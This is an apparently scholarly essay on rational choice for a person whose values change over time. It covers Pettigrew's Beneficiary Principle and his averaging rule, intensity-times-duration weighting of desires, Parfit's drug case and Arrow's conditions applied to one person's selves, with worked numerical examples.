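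This test gives sensible answers in all the cases of real change. But a young person's present preferences may not sustain her future ones either, so it would exclude many of those too. A defender needs some difference between past and future, and the best candidate may be that the future self has to live with the result. If Hare's graduate took the job, he, not the small boy, would spend forty years in the engine cab. That is a good reason to give the graduate's preferences priority, but a weaker reason to give the boy's no weight at all, at least for anyone who thinks people can benefit from things they never experience.

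### Projects and past effort

Blandine's claim on our attention seems stronger than that of Hare's boy, perhaps because she worked for what she wanted. Dorsey (2018), in *Prudence and Past Selves*, argues that no single attitude to time is right for every kind of benefit. He allows that a person may reasonably favour the present and future over the past for some goods, but he defends neutrality between times for long-term projects. His reason is roughly that someone who expects her future self to cooperate with her present projects owes her past self similar cooperation.

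On this account, Blandine can't consistently ignore her years of music while expecting her future self, ten years from now, to carry on with physics. She could avoid the inconsistency by dropping that expectation, but it would be hard to begin a doctorate without it.

One worry is that this commits the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because one has already spent time or money on it. Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, agrees that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that past efforts are not always sunk. A person's present actions can change the "teleological significance" of her past efforts, which is roughly what they contribute to her excellence as someone who pursues aims over time. If Blandine joins the band, her years of practice become the start of a career in music. Otherwise they may have led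 nowhere, unless she can use what she learned for something else.

Kauppinen rejects Dorsey's explanation of why past projects matter and thinks the puzzle he addresses is only apparent. Still, both accounts treat what a person has undertaken as important, so neither gives much reason to count the preference of the boy who merely wanted to drive trains. In Parfit's case, the answer would depend on whether he had spent his youth writing poems or only wishing to be a poet.

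### Pettigrew's Beneficiary Principle

Pettigrew argues from gratitude that past preferences can count. Roshni's grandmother, who has died, did hard manual work to pay for her daughter's schooling, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Roshni knows her grandmother wanted her to go to university, but is leaning slightly against it. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably let her grandmother's wish decide the matter. He then argues that Blandine may likewise let the wishes of her past selves decide, since they missed evenings with friends to practise and study, and without them she would have no university place to accept.

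The cases seem to differ, because Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish and Blandine did. Pettigrew answers that a person is like a group whose members are her selves at different times. On this view, none of Blandine's selves changed its mind, because the music-loving ones kept their values for as long as they existed. This answer requires "self" to be more than a convenient term, so someone who thinks that one person simply had one set of values and then another can reject the comparison.

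From permission he moves to obligation. His intrapersonal Beneficiary Principle holds that a current self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves must give some weight to their preferences. He limits it in several ways:

- An unjust benefit creates no obligation of this kind.
- The obligation is stronger if the person sought the benefit, and weaker if she could not refuse it.
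- A larger sacrifice makes the obligation stronger and raises the minimum weight she must give. Pettigrew is unsure whether the size of the benefit matters too.
- An act is a sacrifice only if the person who makes it does not expect compensation and would not receive any if her intentions were fulfilled.

The last condition is meant to prevent what Pettigrew calls moral blackmail, in which someone does favours to put others in his debt. Such a person is making an investment, and the principle gives him no claim.

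It also creates a difficulty for Blandine. If her younger self practised so that she could become a musician later, she was investing in her own ambition, so the principle does not apply. Pettigrew therefore supposes that she worked to put her later self in a strong position to choose. That was a real sacrifice, so Blandine must give some weight to her old preference for music. But a younger self who wanted her to have a free choice has already got what she worked for, even if Blandine chooses physics. The principle thus gives the old ambition a claim only if the younger self was willing to see it abandoned.

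Pettigrew could relax the condition for past selves, since it is hard to see how a girl could blackmail anyone by practising the piano. Blandine's years of practice would then count in the more natural version of the story too. Even so, the principle would imply only that she owes her earlier preference some weight, and Pettigrew offers no formula for how much. The boy who wanted to drive trains gave up nothing for that preference, so the principle gives the graduate no reason to hesitate.

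## Weighting preferences by how strongly and how long they are held

A more mechanical rule than Pettigrew's gives a definite weight to every preference a person ever has: its intensity (how strongly she holds it) multiplied by its duration (how long she holds it). Each option then gets a score:

> score = the sum of intensity × duration over the preferences the option satisfies, minus the same sum over the preferences it frustrates

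The option with the highest score is best. If a preference grows or fades over the years, we can split its history into short stretches, multiply its strength in each stretch by the length of that stretch, and add up the results.

Heathwood (2014) reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all philosophers who measure wellbeing by desires think stronger desires count for more. They agree less about whether the length of time someone has a desire matters.

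### The case for counting duration

Under this rule, a year of holding a preference counts the same at twenty as at seventy. A thirty-year commitment outweighs an equally strong whim, but a brief preference can still prevail if it is strong enough. Suppose that for ninety days a patient mildly wishes (strength 1) to get through an illness without morphine, and then spends one day in agony wanting it at strength 100. Multiplying strength by days gives 90 for refusing morphine and 100 for taking it, so the rule favors taking it.

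Bostrom argues in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* that a desire's weight is proportional to its duration, other things being equal. In his main example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and someone has to paint a wall after they are dead. Alice always wants it painted yellow. Bob wants it painted blue during his first hour of life and green during his second, and all three desires are equally strong. If duration didn't matter, the three colours would be equally good. But yellow would give Alice all she wanted, while blue or green would give Bob only half of what he wanted. Treating the colours as equally good would make Bob's half-satisfaction worth as much as Alice's full satisfaction, and reward him for changing his mind.

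Bostrom then divides each life into one-minute segments and counts each segment's desires equally. This gives yellow 120 units, and blue and green 60 each. Two people like Bob would tie with Alice, and three would outweigh her by 180 to 120 (Bostrom writes 160 instead of 180, apparently by mistake).

The argument works better between people than within one life. Treating Alice and Bob as equals determines the total weight of Bob's desires, but not how to divide that weight between blue and green. We could give all of it to green, which he wanted last, and still count the two people equally. Bostrom objects that, according to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of a distant person's desires is the most recent, so someone with a fast spaceship could escape an obligation. But all observers agree on the order of events within one person's life, so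 the objection doesn't apply to a woman who gives priority to the latest of her own desires.

### An example with three different winners

A woman owns a field and cares what happens to it after she dies. From twenty to fifty, she mildly wants it to stay a meadow. From fifty to sixty-five, she wants an orchard there, and for the last year of her life she strongly wants an observatory. None of these wishes depends on her continuing to hold it, and their strengths can be compared on a single scale.

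| | Intensity | Years | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Orchard | 6 | 15 | 90 |
| Observatory | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The field has room for only one of the three, so each option satisfies one wish and frustrates the other two:

| Weight | Meadow | Orchard | Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity alone | 2 − 16 = −14 | 6 − 12 = −6 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Duration alone | 30 − 16 = 14 | 15 − 31 = −16 | 1 − 45 = −44 |
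| Intensity × duration | 60 − 100 = −40 | 90 − 70 = 20 | 10 − 150 = −140 |

She wanted the observatory most strongly and the meadow longest, but the orchard scores highest when intensity is multiplied by duration. The observatory would score highest on that measure only if she had wanted it for more than nine years. Most executors would probably build the observatory anyway, because it was her last wish.

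Subtracting the frustrated preferences does not change the ranking here, because every option affects the same three preferences. It can change the ranking when the options determine which preferences she will have.

### Choices hidden in the formula

"Duration" could mean how long she has the wish or how long the thing she wishes for would last. The formula uses the duration of the wish. An observatory might stand for a century and an orchard for twenty years, and if we multiplied by those figures instead, the observatory would beat the orchard by 1,000 to 120. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that a pleasure lasting twice as long is twice as good. The ambiguity hardly arises for pleasures, because a pleasure is over when the person stops feeling it, but a desire may last forty years and concern a single afternoon. Using the duration of the desire seems right for the field,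 because her longing for an observatory presumably already reflects how long it would stand, and multiplying by a hundred years would count that twice.

Bykvist avoids the issue of duration by assuming that all the attitudes in his matrix, and the periods they are about, are equally long. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007), which deals with preferences that depend on the life a person leads, similarly assumes that each attitude keeps the same strength throughout a life and that all the lives are equally long. His conclusions therefore don't support any particular way of weighing long-held preferences against briefly held ones.

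We also have to decide whether to count latent preferences, Bostrom's term for those a person still has while asleep or thinking about something else. One argument for counting them is that killing someone without warning is wrong even if he has no conscious desire to stay alive at that moment. Bostrom thinks this argument is hasty, since the victim may have consciously had that desire before, and his death also frustrates other conscious desires, such as wanting to go on a ski trip.

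If preferences count only while a person is conscious of them, lasting commitments get much less weight. Someone who thinks about a commitment for ten minutes a week has thought about it for 260 hours after thirty years. An equally strong craving that fills four hours a day reaches that total in 65 days.

When a preference's weight is its strength multiplied by its duration, it matters less whether wanting the same thing for thirty years is one preference or thirty. At strength 2, one preference held for thirty years weighs as much as thirty preferences held for one year each. A rule that simply counts preferences would give different totals. Bostrom imagines that Bob's favourite colour drifts gradually from blue to green, so that he has infinitely many slightly different desires. If each counted as much as Alice's single desire, Bob would outweigh a thousand people like her.

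Finally, the formula counts all the time she holds a preference, including time before it is satisfied. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* would count only the time when she knowingly has what she wants. None of the woman's wishes about her field would then count, because she dies before any of them can come true. For things that happen during her life, her earlier wishes would not count either, which leaves something close to the diagonal of the matrix, with longer satisfactions counting for more.

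### Parfit's drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory summative if it adds up a person's fulfilled desires and subtracts her unfulfilled ones. How much each desire counts depends on its intensity. Parfit allows that it may also depend on how long she had the desire, but suggests that this may be a weakness.

Parfit's main objection to summative theories is a case about a drug. Someone offers to inject a woman with a drug that will make her wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injections are pleasant or painful in themselves, but the desire becomes very painful if she does not satisfy it within an hour. She will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once, and the rest of her life will go on as before. She would rather not be an addict and will always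 regret becoming one, but this preference is much weaker than her morning cravings. Parfit finds it implausible that the first injection benefits her, yet a summative theory seems to imply that it does, because it gives her a strong desire that she can fulfil every morning.

If duration counts, the result depends on how long her wish not to be an addict is taken to last. Suppose each craving has strength 100 and lasts ten minutes, while the wish has strength 1 and lasts all day. A day with the drug scores 1,000 − 1,440 = −440, and a day without it scores 1,440, so the rule favors skipping the injection. But if the wish counts only during the ten minutes a day when she thinks about it, a day with the drug scores 990 and a day without it scores 10, so the rule favors the injection.

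The formula also favors the drug if she puts off each injection for fifty minutes. The delay raises the craving's product to 5,000 and the day's score to 3,560, although it gives her nothing she wants. So the formula can avoid Parfit's conclusion in the original case by giving little weight to desires that she satisfies promptly, but that hardly seems a good reason to reject the drug.

Another response is to ignore desires that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit points out that someone in severe pain would also prefer not to have her desire for it to stop, and that desire obviously matters. We could instead give satisfied preferences no value and subtract only the frustrated ones. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, raise the question of whether satisfying a preference is better than never having had it. Subtracting only frustrations would explain what is wrong with the drug,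 but it would also mean that learning to love music could never in itself make anyone's life better.

Heathwood, who defends adding up desires, doubts that the case is possible. On Parfit's account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while she is having it, so the injections would be pleasant after all. The addiction would then resemble a harmless fondness for morning coffee. Heathwood also suggests that a summative theory could count only desires for things a person finds truly appealing, and leave out mere dispositions to go and get something. This second reply seems better. If the craving is only a powerful urge and the injection has no appeal for her, the 100 measures the strength of an urge that the theory should not count.

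### Local and global preferences

Parfit instead distinguishes local preferences from global ones, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. He thinks only global preferences should count. The woman's desire for this morning's injection is local, and her preference for a life without addiction is global. He says she already took the daily cravings into account when she formed the global preference, so we shouldn't count them again.

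The distinction also lets Parfit reject a very long, dull life. He compares fifty superb years with an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living. If each dull day adds a little value, enough of them will total more than the fifty years, but he would globally prefer the fifty.

Heathwood replies that summative theories can count global preferences too. If someone spends the dull life constantly wishing for the other one, that frustrated preference subtracts a lot from her total. If she has no such wish, Heathwood suggests approaching the long life in steps from the fifty-year one, each doubling the length and making each year about 95 per cent as good as in the previous step. Each step looks like an improvement and multiplies the total by 1.9. After ten steps, she would have 51,200 years, each about 60 per cent as good as the original fifty. It is hard to say at which step she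 should stop.

The boundary between local and global preferences is also vague. Heathwood notes that even the hope of becoming a philosopher is not about one's whole life, while a single injection is a part of life that someone could consider as a whole. Some people live from day to day and have no global preferences, yet their lives can surely go well or badly.

For conflicts between different times, the most serious limitation is that global preferences change too. Parfit's answer works in the drug case because the woman prefers a life without addiction both before and after the injection. But Nagel's person changes their view of what makes a good life between the ages of twenty and seventy, and both views are global, so restricting the rule to global preferences doesn't resolve the conflict.

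We can even change the drug case so that the injection scores higher on the global version. Suppose the woman has wanted a life without addiction for ten years, at strength 5, and has forty years left. The new drug would also make her glad to be an addict, at strength 10, for the rest of her life. Counting only global preferences, taking the drug scores 10 × 40 − 5 × 10 = 350. Refusing it scores 5 × 50 = 250, because she would keep her original preference and satisfy it for all fifty years.

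Heathwood describes a case in which a billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career. None of these appeals to the person, but the offer includes a pill that will gradually make them want all three. The person would then get far more of what they wanted than in their present life. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for him, but he would refuse the offer and doesn't think refusing is irrational. His position is consistent, but it means that we can work out which life is better by totalling satisfied preferences and still not know which to choose.

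### The late convert

Suppose a woman is an atheist from twenty to seventy and wants, at strength 5, never to take part in worship. At seventy she converts, and for the fifteen years until her death she wants to worship, at strength 10. Multiplying strength by years gives her old wish 5 × 50 = 250 and her new one 10 × 15 = 150, so by this measure she should not worship. Her new wish would have to be more than three times as strong as the old one to outweigh it. Had she converted at thirty, after only ten years of atheism, the new wish would have equalled the old one after five years.

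If the two preferences are equally strong, a person who converts after the midpoint of her adult life will always have held the old preference for longer, so the new one can never outweigh it. With the numbers above, the new preference would outweigh the old one if she lived past ninety-five, so whether she should go to church could depend on a medical forecast. This is odd, because a longer life expectancy doesn't make faith or atheism more convincing.

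In a simpler example from Heathwood, someone wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. It seems best for him not to jump, however long and strongly he wanted to before. One could say that his old wish was conditional on his still having it. But the atheist's wish may have been unconditional, like Bykvist's wish to stay honest.

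Heathwood adds that if the man will regret for years that he never jumped, it may have been in his interest to force himself to jump. So how long a preference lasts may still matter when the preference is about the past. He suggests this may be because people can be aware that a wish about the past has come true, but cannot yet experience the satisfaction of a wish about the future.

Reducing the weight of older preferences doesn't help much. Suppose we discount the past continuously at 5 per cent a year. The atheist's fifty years then count as about 18 at the moment of her conversion, which gives her old wish a weight of about 92. Fifteen years of faith would outweigh that, but the faith of a convert with one year to live would not. Sarch (2013) argues in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time* that a similar case can be constructed for any discount rate.

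Sarch nevertheless argues that people who measure welfare by actual desires should accept that satisfying a long-gone desire can add to welfare. He says we naturally care more about our current selves because we experience them more vividly than we remember our earlier ones, but that this does not show that serving the current self always adds the most welfare to the whole life. Heathwood objects that counting long-gone desires can be as paternalistic as a theory that ignores what people want. Bykvist says we should respect the autonomy of the person as she is at each time.

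Sarch's explanation doesn't remove the difficulty, because we can react the same way to a stranger's conversion, which doesn't involve our own current self. We can just about believe that the convert's life is less successful because it contains a large unfulfilled commitment, but it is much harder to believe that she should stay out of church at seventy because she has been an atheist for so long.

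## Averaging the utilities of past, present and future selves

Multiplying a preference's intensity by its duration fixes in advance how much each part of a life counts, so the late convert's fifty years of atheism outweigh her faith. Pettigrew's rule, the Aggregate Utility Solution, can also count the preferences of every self, but it doesn't fix their weights. He again treats a person's selves as members of a group and looks for the preferences of the group as a whole, much as climate scientists combine their separate estimates of sea-level rise into one.

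### Expected utility with changing values

The rule extends expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice. In that theory, a person lists the possible states of the world, estimates how likely each would be if she took a given option, and assigns a utility to each outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and she should choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a walk with an umbrella has a utility of 6 in any weather, while a walk without one has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 7, so she should leave it at home. If the chance is 50 per cent, going without has an expected utility of only 5, so she should take the umbrella.

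This calculation needs a single utility for each outcome, but a person whose values change has several. Pettigrew combines them in four steps:

1. List the possible states. Each state describes the outside world and also how her utilities develop over time, so it determines which selves she will have.
2. For each state, take the utility that each of those selves assigns to living in that state's world, and work out a weighted average. The weights for a state add up to 1.
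3. For each option, multiply each state's average by the probability she now gives to that state if she takes the option, and add up the results.
4. Choose the option with the highest total.

As a formula:

> V(a) = Σₛ P(s if a) × [ Σᵢ α(s,i) × U(s,i,a) ]

Here V(a) is the value of option a, and P(s if a) is the probability she now assigns to state s if she takes a. U(s,i,a) is the utility that her self at time i in state s assigns to taking a and living in that world, and α(s,i) is that self's weight.

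Each self rates the whole outcome, not just her own period, so now-for-then preferences count. The rule can therefore allow Chinara to write her novel. The selves who do the writing value a life in which she finishes the book, and their ratings still count after she stops caring about it.

### Aneri's choice

Pettigrew gives numbers for Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job as a conservation officer:

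| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she joins the police | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| If she takes the conservation job | 5 | 5 | 5 |

To keep the example simple, he gives the past self no weight. If the present self has weight α and the future self has the rest, the police score 3α + 10(1 − α), while conservation scores 5 whatever the weights. The two are equal when α is 5/7, or about 0.71, so Aneri should choose conservation if her present self gets more weight than that and the police if it gets less.

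The choice flips when her present self's weight is 5/7, because her present self would lose 2 by joining the police and her future self would gain 5. These numbers make joining the police look better than it does in the story, where police work would suit the later Aneri only very slightly better than conservation suits her now. If we replace the 10 with 5.5, the gain shrinks to 0.5 and the choice flips at 0.2, so she should join only if her future self gets more than 80 per cent of the weight.

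Aneri may also be unsure whether police work would change her. Suppose she weights her present and future selves equally and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her values will change as in the table. Life in the police averages 6.5 if they change and 3 if they don't, so its expected value is 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.1, slightly higher than the value of conservation. At a 50 per cent chance, the expected value would be 4.75 and she should turn the police down.

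### Combining beliefs and utilities separately

A group could combine its members' views in three ways. It could combine their rankings of the options, as in voting, but rankings leave out how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. It could average the expected utility that each member assigns to each option. Or it could combine the members' beliefs and utilities separately, then calculate expected utilities from the results. Pettigrew prefers the last method because people can agree on a choice for conflicting reasons.

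In his example, Isaak and Jeremy are choosing a restaurant. Either Silvio's is serving baked ziti and Thai Garden is serving chicken curry (menu 1), or Silvio's is serving meatballs and Thai Garden is serving vegetable curry (menu 2).

| | Chance of menu 1 | Silvio's, menu 1 | Thai Garden, menu 1 | Silvio's, menu 2 | Thai Garden, menu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaak | 10% | 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
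| Jeremy | 90% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 50% | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Isaak would love the chicken curry but doubts that Thai Garden is serving it. Jeremy expects Thai Garden to serve the curry but would rather have the ziti. Both therefore prefer Silvio's, which has an expected utility of 2.1 to Thai Garden's 1.9 for Isaak, and 3.7 to 2.9 for Jeremy. Yet if we average their beliefs and utilities first, Thai Garden has the higher expected utility, 4 to 2.5.

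Pettigrew defends sending two people to a restaurant that neither would choose, which may seem perverse, by comparing them to two historians working in different archives. Each historian has found one of two documents that together would prove a controversial theory, and each thinks it unlikely that the other document exists. Both consider the theory improbable, but anyone who combined their evidence would accept it. Pettigrew concludes that we should combine the reasons behind people's judgments before we combine the judgments. The historians' case supports this conclusion better than the diners' case does, because each historian has evidence that the other lacks, while the diners may just be guessing differently about the menu.

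The diners' complaint matters less when the members of the group are one person's selves, because Pettigrew then uses only the person's present beliefs instead of an average. He does this provided her present beliefs are rational, because they should already take account of what she learned earlier. He adds that members of a group cannot complain if the person deciding for them uses his own beliefs after taking theirs into account, because they all want true beliefs. They could complain if he used only his own utilities.

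Pettigrew's rule deals sensibly with old ambitions that rested on ignorance. Suppose a ten-year-old girl wants to be a vet because she loves animals and thinks vets spend their days with healthy puppies. If she averaged her past and present expected utilities as an adult, her childhood mistake would count in favour of veterinary school. Under Pettigrew's rule, the girl contributes only her values, and the woman applies what she now knows about the job.

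### When the answer depends on the description

Combining beliefs and utilities separately can rule out an option that everyone prefers, a problem Pettigrew takes from work by Matthias Hild. Suppose Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both rate at 0, or see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura rates the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75 per cent sure that the film is the biography. Noni rates the biography at −5 and the drama at 3, and is 75 per cent sure that it is the drama. Each therefore gives seeing *Washington* an expected utility of 1, and if we average those figures, they should go. But if we average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds get −1, and they should stay at home.

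The same thing can happen within one life. Suppose Maura is a woman's past self and Noni is her present self, so both her tastes and her guess about the film have changed. The answer again depends on whether she counts "seeing *Washington*" as one outcome or two.

Pettigrew's example for a single person is about adopting a child called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. His utilities for each possibility will change as he learns more about her, but at every time he gives being her parent an overall utility of 2, against 1 for not adopting. He should therefore adopt if he treats being her parent as one outcome, but not if he treats the two temperaments separately, because adopting then scores 0.

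This calculation is questionable because it gives a total probability of one third to futures in which he becomes certain of Sophie's temperament and is wrong, although the example assumes that his present beliefs match what he expects to believe later. If we give those futures no probability, and make the rest fit what he would come to believe in each, adopting scores 2 on the detailed description as well, and the reversal disappears. The film example does not have this flaw, so the problem is real at least for past selves whose beliefs are out of date.

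Pettigrew responds that the right level of description includes everything about the outcomes that any of a person's past, present or possible future selves cares about. More detail would leave every self's utilities unchanged, so it could not change the decision. In the film example, this means distinguishing the biography from the drama, and the woman should stay at home. That seems right, because the case for going depended on a guess she no longer accepts. But this standard is demanding, since she would have to know what matters to selves she may never become.

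### The argument for weighted averages

Utilities can also be combined by taking their median, or by multiplying them together and taking a root. Pettigrew defends weighted averages using a principle of minimal mutilation, under which a group's attitudes should be no further from its members' attitudes than necessary.

He illustrates it with three people who rate two ways of spending an evening:

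| | Cinema | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 |
| Quentin | 6 | 3 |

Suppose someone proposes 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts as the group's utilities. Raising darts to 4 and leaving the cinema at 6 would bring the group's utilities closer to those of all three people, so the first proposal is further from them than it needs to be.

To make the argument general, Pettigrew needs a measure of distance. He sets out five conditions for it, one of which is that two people get no further apart when they form identical attitudes to something new. Together, the conditions imply that we should rank distances as we do for points in ordinary space. If we plot the three people on a graph, the weighted averages of their utilities are the points on and inside the triangle between them. A theorem then gives two results:

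- For any point outside the triangle, some other point is closer to all three people.
- For any point on or inside it, every alternative is further from at least one of them.

The same reasoning supports expected utility theory. A person who does not know which state is actual can think of herself as a group of advisers, one for each possible state, who each know that their state is the actual one. If she averages their evaluations of an option, weighting each by the probability she gives that adviser's state, the result is the option's expected utility.

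However, the argument excludes less than it seems to. In the state where Aneri joins the police, her selves' utilities are 3, 3 and 10. Minimal mutilation rules out valuing that life at 2 or 11, but it allows any value from 3 to 10, since each is a weighted average of those utilities. Pettigrew also allows the weights to vary between states, so someone could even judge every life by its least satisfied self, by giving that self all the weight. Requiring the same weights in every state would exclude more, but it still would not settle Aneri's choice.

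### Erik, whose values do not change

Before setting any weights, we need to check that the person's values really change. For example, Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park full of terrifying rides when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. He would love the trip today but probably won't enjoy it at ninety.

Pettigrew thinks Erik should decline, and that he can see this without weighing his present self against his older one. He compares the case to ordering ice cream on Monday for delivery on Friday, when you like lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays. You should order the chocolate, because you value the pleasure of eating on both days and only the flavour that provides it has changed. Erik likewise values bodily pleasure throughout his life, so even now he has no reason to want a trip that will give him none.

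Erik's case resembles Moreno's young grape-lover, and the two philosophers reach the same practical conclusion. Aneri's case is different because there is no obvious single thing, like pleasure, that she always values but gets from different sources at different times. We could say she always values getting what she prefers, but that would bring back the rule that Pettigrew rejects because of Chinara's novel.

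### Discounting and connectedness

Pettigrew does not think rationality requires equal weights. One of his reasons is alienation, since someone who weighted all her selves equally could end up living by values she does not recognise as her own. An alternative is to give less weight to selves further in the future, which economists call discounting.

People often defend discounting because they may not live to enjoy later benefits. Pettigrew thinks this explains only a little of why people discount. Suppose someone would rather have one block of chocolate today than two in a week, and would enjoy each block equally whenever she ate it. If the risk of death were her only reason, she would have to think she had at least a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week.

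He prefers Parfit's defence, which appeals to psychological connectedness, meaning how much two selves share in memories, beliefs, hopes and so on. Just as a person may care more about a treat for her closest friend than about one for a stranger, she may care more about her self next month than about her self in thirty years, because she has more in common with next month's self. Since this discount depends on connectedness rather than time itself, the argument would give her no reason to discount the utilities of a distant future self who was just as closely connected to her.

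Pettigrew counts three kinds of connection between selves as reasons to give a past or future self extra weight. A past self may have made sacrifices that benefit the present self, as in Blandine's case. Two selves may share memories and beliefs. They may also share values, so Aneri can reasonably give less weight to the police officer she might become than to a future self who still values self-direction. This partly protects a person's present values, because the more a change would alter her, the less weight her changed self gets. Even so, with the numbers in the table, Aneri should join the police if her future police officer self gets more than two sevenths of the weight.

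### Fernando's pension

Fernando can sign a binding agreement under which his pension scheme will give 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and he now wants to sign it. In the 2018 manuscript, he expects he will later prefer to give the money to his children. In the published book, his retired self would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets.

Pettigrew doesn't attach numbers to the case when he introduces it, but some invented ones show how the weights work:

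| | Before retirement | After retirement |
|---|---|---|
| If he signs | 8 | 3 |
| If he does not sign | 2 | 7 |

Signing scores higher if the selves before retirement get more than 40 per cent of the weight. Suppose Fernando is sixty, will retire at sixty-five and die at eighty-five, and gives his past selves no weight. If every remaining year counts equally, the five years before retirement get only 20 per cent, so he should not sign. But if the weight of each year declines steadily, halving every five years, those five years get about 52 per cent and he should sign.

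Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reports that Pettigrew thinks Fernando should act on his present values and bind himself. This is roughly because Fernando is more closely connected to his present self than to his other selves, since he shares more memories and values with it. Giving his present self more weight also keeps him from dropping his values whenever others would be easier to satisfy.

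### How much the rule leaves open

Such reasons can make some weights more sensible than others, but Pettigrew says that few absolute constraints apply to the weights, and that these are more moral than rational. As Burri reads him, the only rational constraint is that the weights add up to 1.

Someone can therefore give all the weight to her present self without being irrational, and the rule then gives the same answers as a simple present-aim theory. This is awkward for Pettigrew, who complained that such a theory makes the present self a dictator. He can still say that her choice of weights is unreasonable, or even wrong if she owes something to a past self that made sacrifices for her. But that criticism depends on his views about the weights, which someone could reject while accepting the averaging rule.

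Burri concludes that the rule is of limited practical use, because whether Fernando signs or refuses, he can find weights that support his choice. Burri then describes Fernanda, who has the opposite values, to show that connectedness does not settle such choices. She now wants to spend the money on portraits, but knows that after retiring she will prefer to give it to charity. If connectedness alone settled the choice, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable for her to give her retired self more weight because that self's values are morally better.

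Pettigrew could accept this by adding moral quality to his list of reasons for giving a self more weight, since he does not claim that the list is complete. Burri sees this flexibility as part of the problem, because a rule that can include any such reason offers little guidance of its own. Pettigrew could instead keep morality out of the weights and say that Fernanda has a moral reason to give to charity regardless of what any of her selves prefers. This seems the better reply, because if giving to charity is right, that is presumably not because she will one day want to do it.

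### Other objections and possible replies

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects to tying discounting to connectedness. As Pettigrew explains the objection, a person loses most of her short-term memories of this moment between one minute and one hour from now. A year later, those memories are already gone, so another fifty-nine minutes make hardly any difference. Weights that follow connectedness therefore fall steeply at first and then level off. Her preference between two later rewards can then reverse as they come closer, which would allow someone to exploit her. Pettigrew accepts that such a person will typically be exploitable but denies that this makes her irrational.

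Strohmaier (2021), in another review of the book, suggests that readers may want more than three pages on higher-order utilities, which measure how much a person values having certain values. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who cares only about serious things but wishes he cared a little more about frivolous ones. His friend Gail has the balance he would like, and he expects to become more like her if they spend time together. The example may suggest that people should follow such wishes whenever they choose who to become.

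Pettigrew gives two reasons why higher-order wishes cannot settle these conflicts in general. First, they may change along with the values they are about. A man who is happy without children may approve of preferring that life now, and approve just as much of his love for a child if he adopts one. Second, the higher-order wish should not always win. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes she preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by becoming less snobbish and dropping the wish. Pettigrew could still use these wishes to adjust the weights, so that Giang gives extra weight to a future self who resembles Gail.

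Burri reports another worry, from L. A. Paul and Sarah Moss, that people cannot adequately predict how an experience unlike any they have had will change their values. The rule lets Aneri divide her confidence between several possible futures, as in the calculation above, so she does not need an exact prediction. But she needs a probability for each future, and a prospective parent may have little idea what those probabilities should be.

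Another problem with averaging is that it can favour a shorter life. Suppose a woman has had two selves so far, and both rate her life at 8 if it ends now. An operation would give her ten more years, but her values would change, and the new self would rate the whole life at 6. If the earlier selves still rate it at 8 and all three count equally, the average falls to about 7.3. The rule would favour refusing the operation, even if the new self would be glad to be alive. Pettigrew could reply that the earlier selves presumably want to go on living and would rate the longer life more highly. If both rated it above 9, the average would rise above 8. This reply works for most people, but not for someone who does not care now whether she lives to become that later self.

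Despite these gaps, the rule can help people see where they disagree. Two friends advising Aneri may discover that they agree about how well each job would suit her, now and later, but that one gives her present self 60 per cent of the weight and the other gives it 80. They can then argue about how much she should care about the person she would become. Burri recommends the book to people facing such choices anyway, because no work in decision theory "can ultimately do much better".

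## Treating the times of a life as voters

A voting rule takes each self's ranking of the options from best to worst and combines these into a single ranking for the person. Under majority voting, for instance, A comes above B if more selves prefer A to B than prefer B to A. Averaging, by contrast, needs a number for how strongly each self values each outcome. Needing only rankings is useful when memory is poor. A woman of sixty may know that at twenty she would rather have lived abroad than at home, without remembering how much she cared.

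The selves rank whole options, so their now-for-then preferences count here too. Pettigrew considers this approach but rejects it and settles on averages. His reasons come from social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' preferences.

### Arrow's theorem inside one life

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow set out conditions that he thought any reasonable rule for combining rankings should meet. Pettigrew discusses three of them, which become the following when the voters are one person's selves:

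- **Weak Pareto:** if every self prefers A to B, the person's ranking puts A above B.
- **No Dictator:** there is no self whose ranking always becomes the person's ranking, whatever the other selves prefer.
- **Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives:** whether the person's ranking puts A above B depends only on how each self orders A and B, and not on where any self places a third option.

Gaertner (2018) lists two more requirements in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*. The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, and the ranking it returns must be fully rational. The second requirement excludes cycles, in which A is above B, B above C and C above A. Majority voting can produce cycles, and *Voting paradox with a single voter* (2020) points out that they can arise even for one person who compares risky options attribute by attribute.

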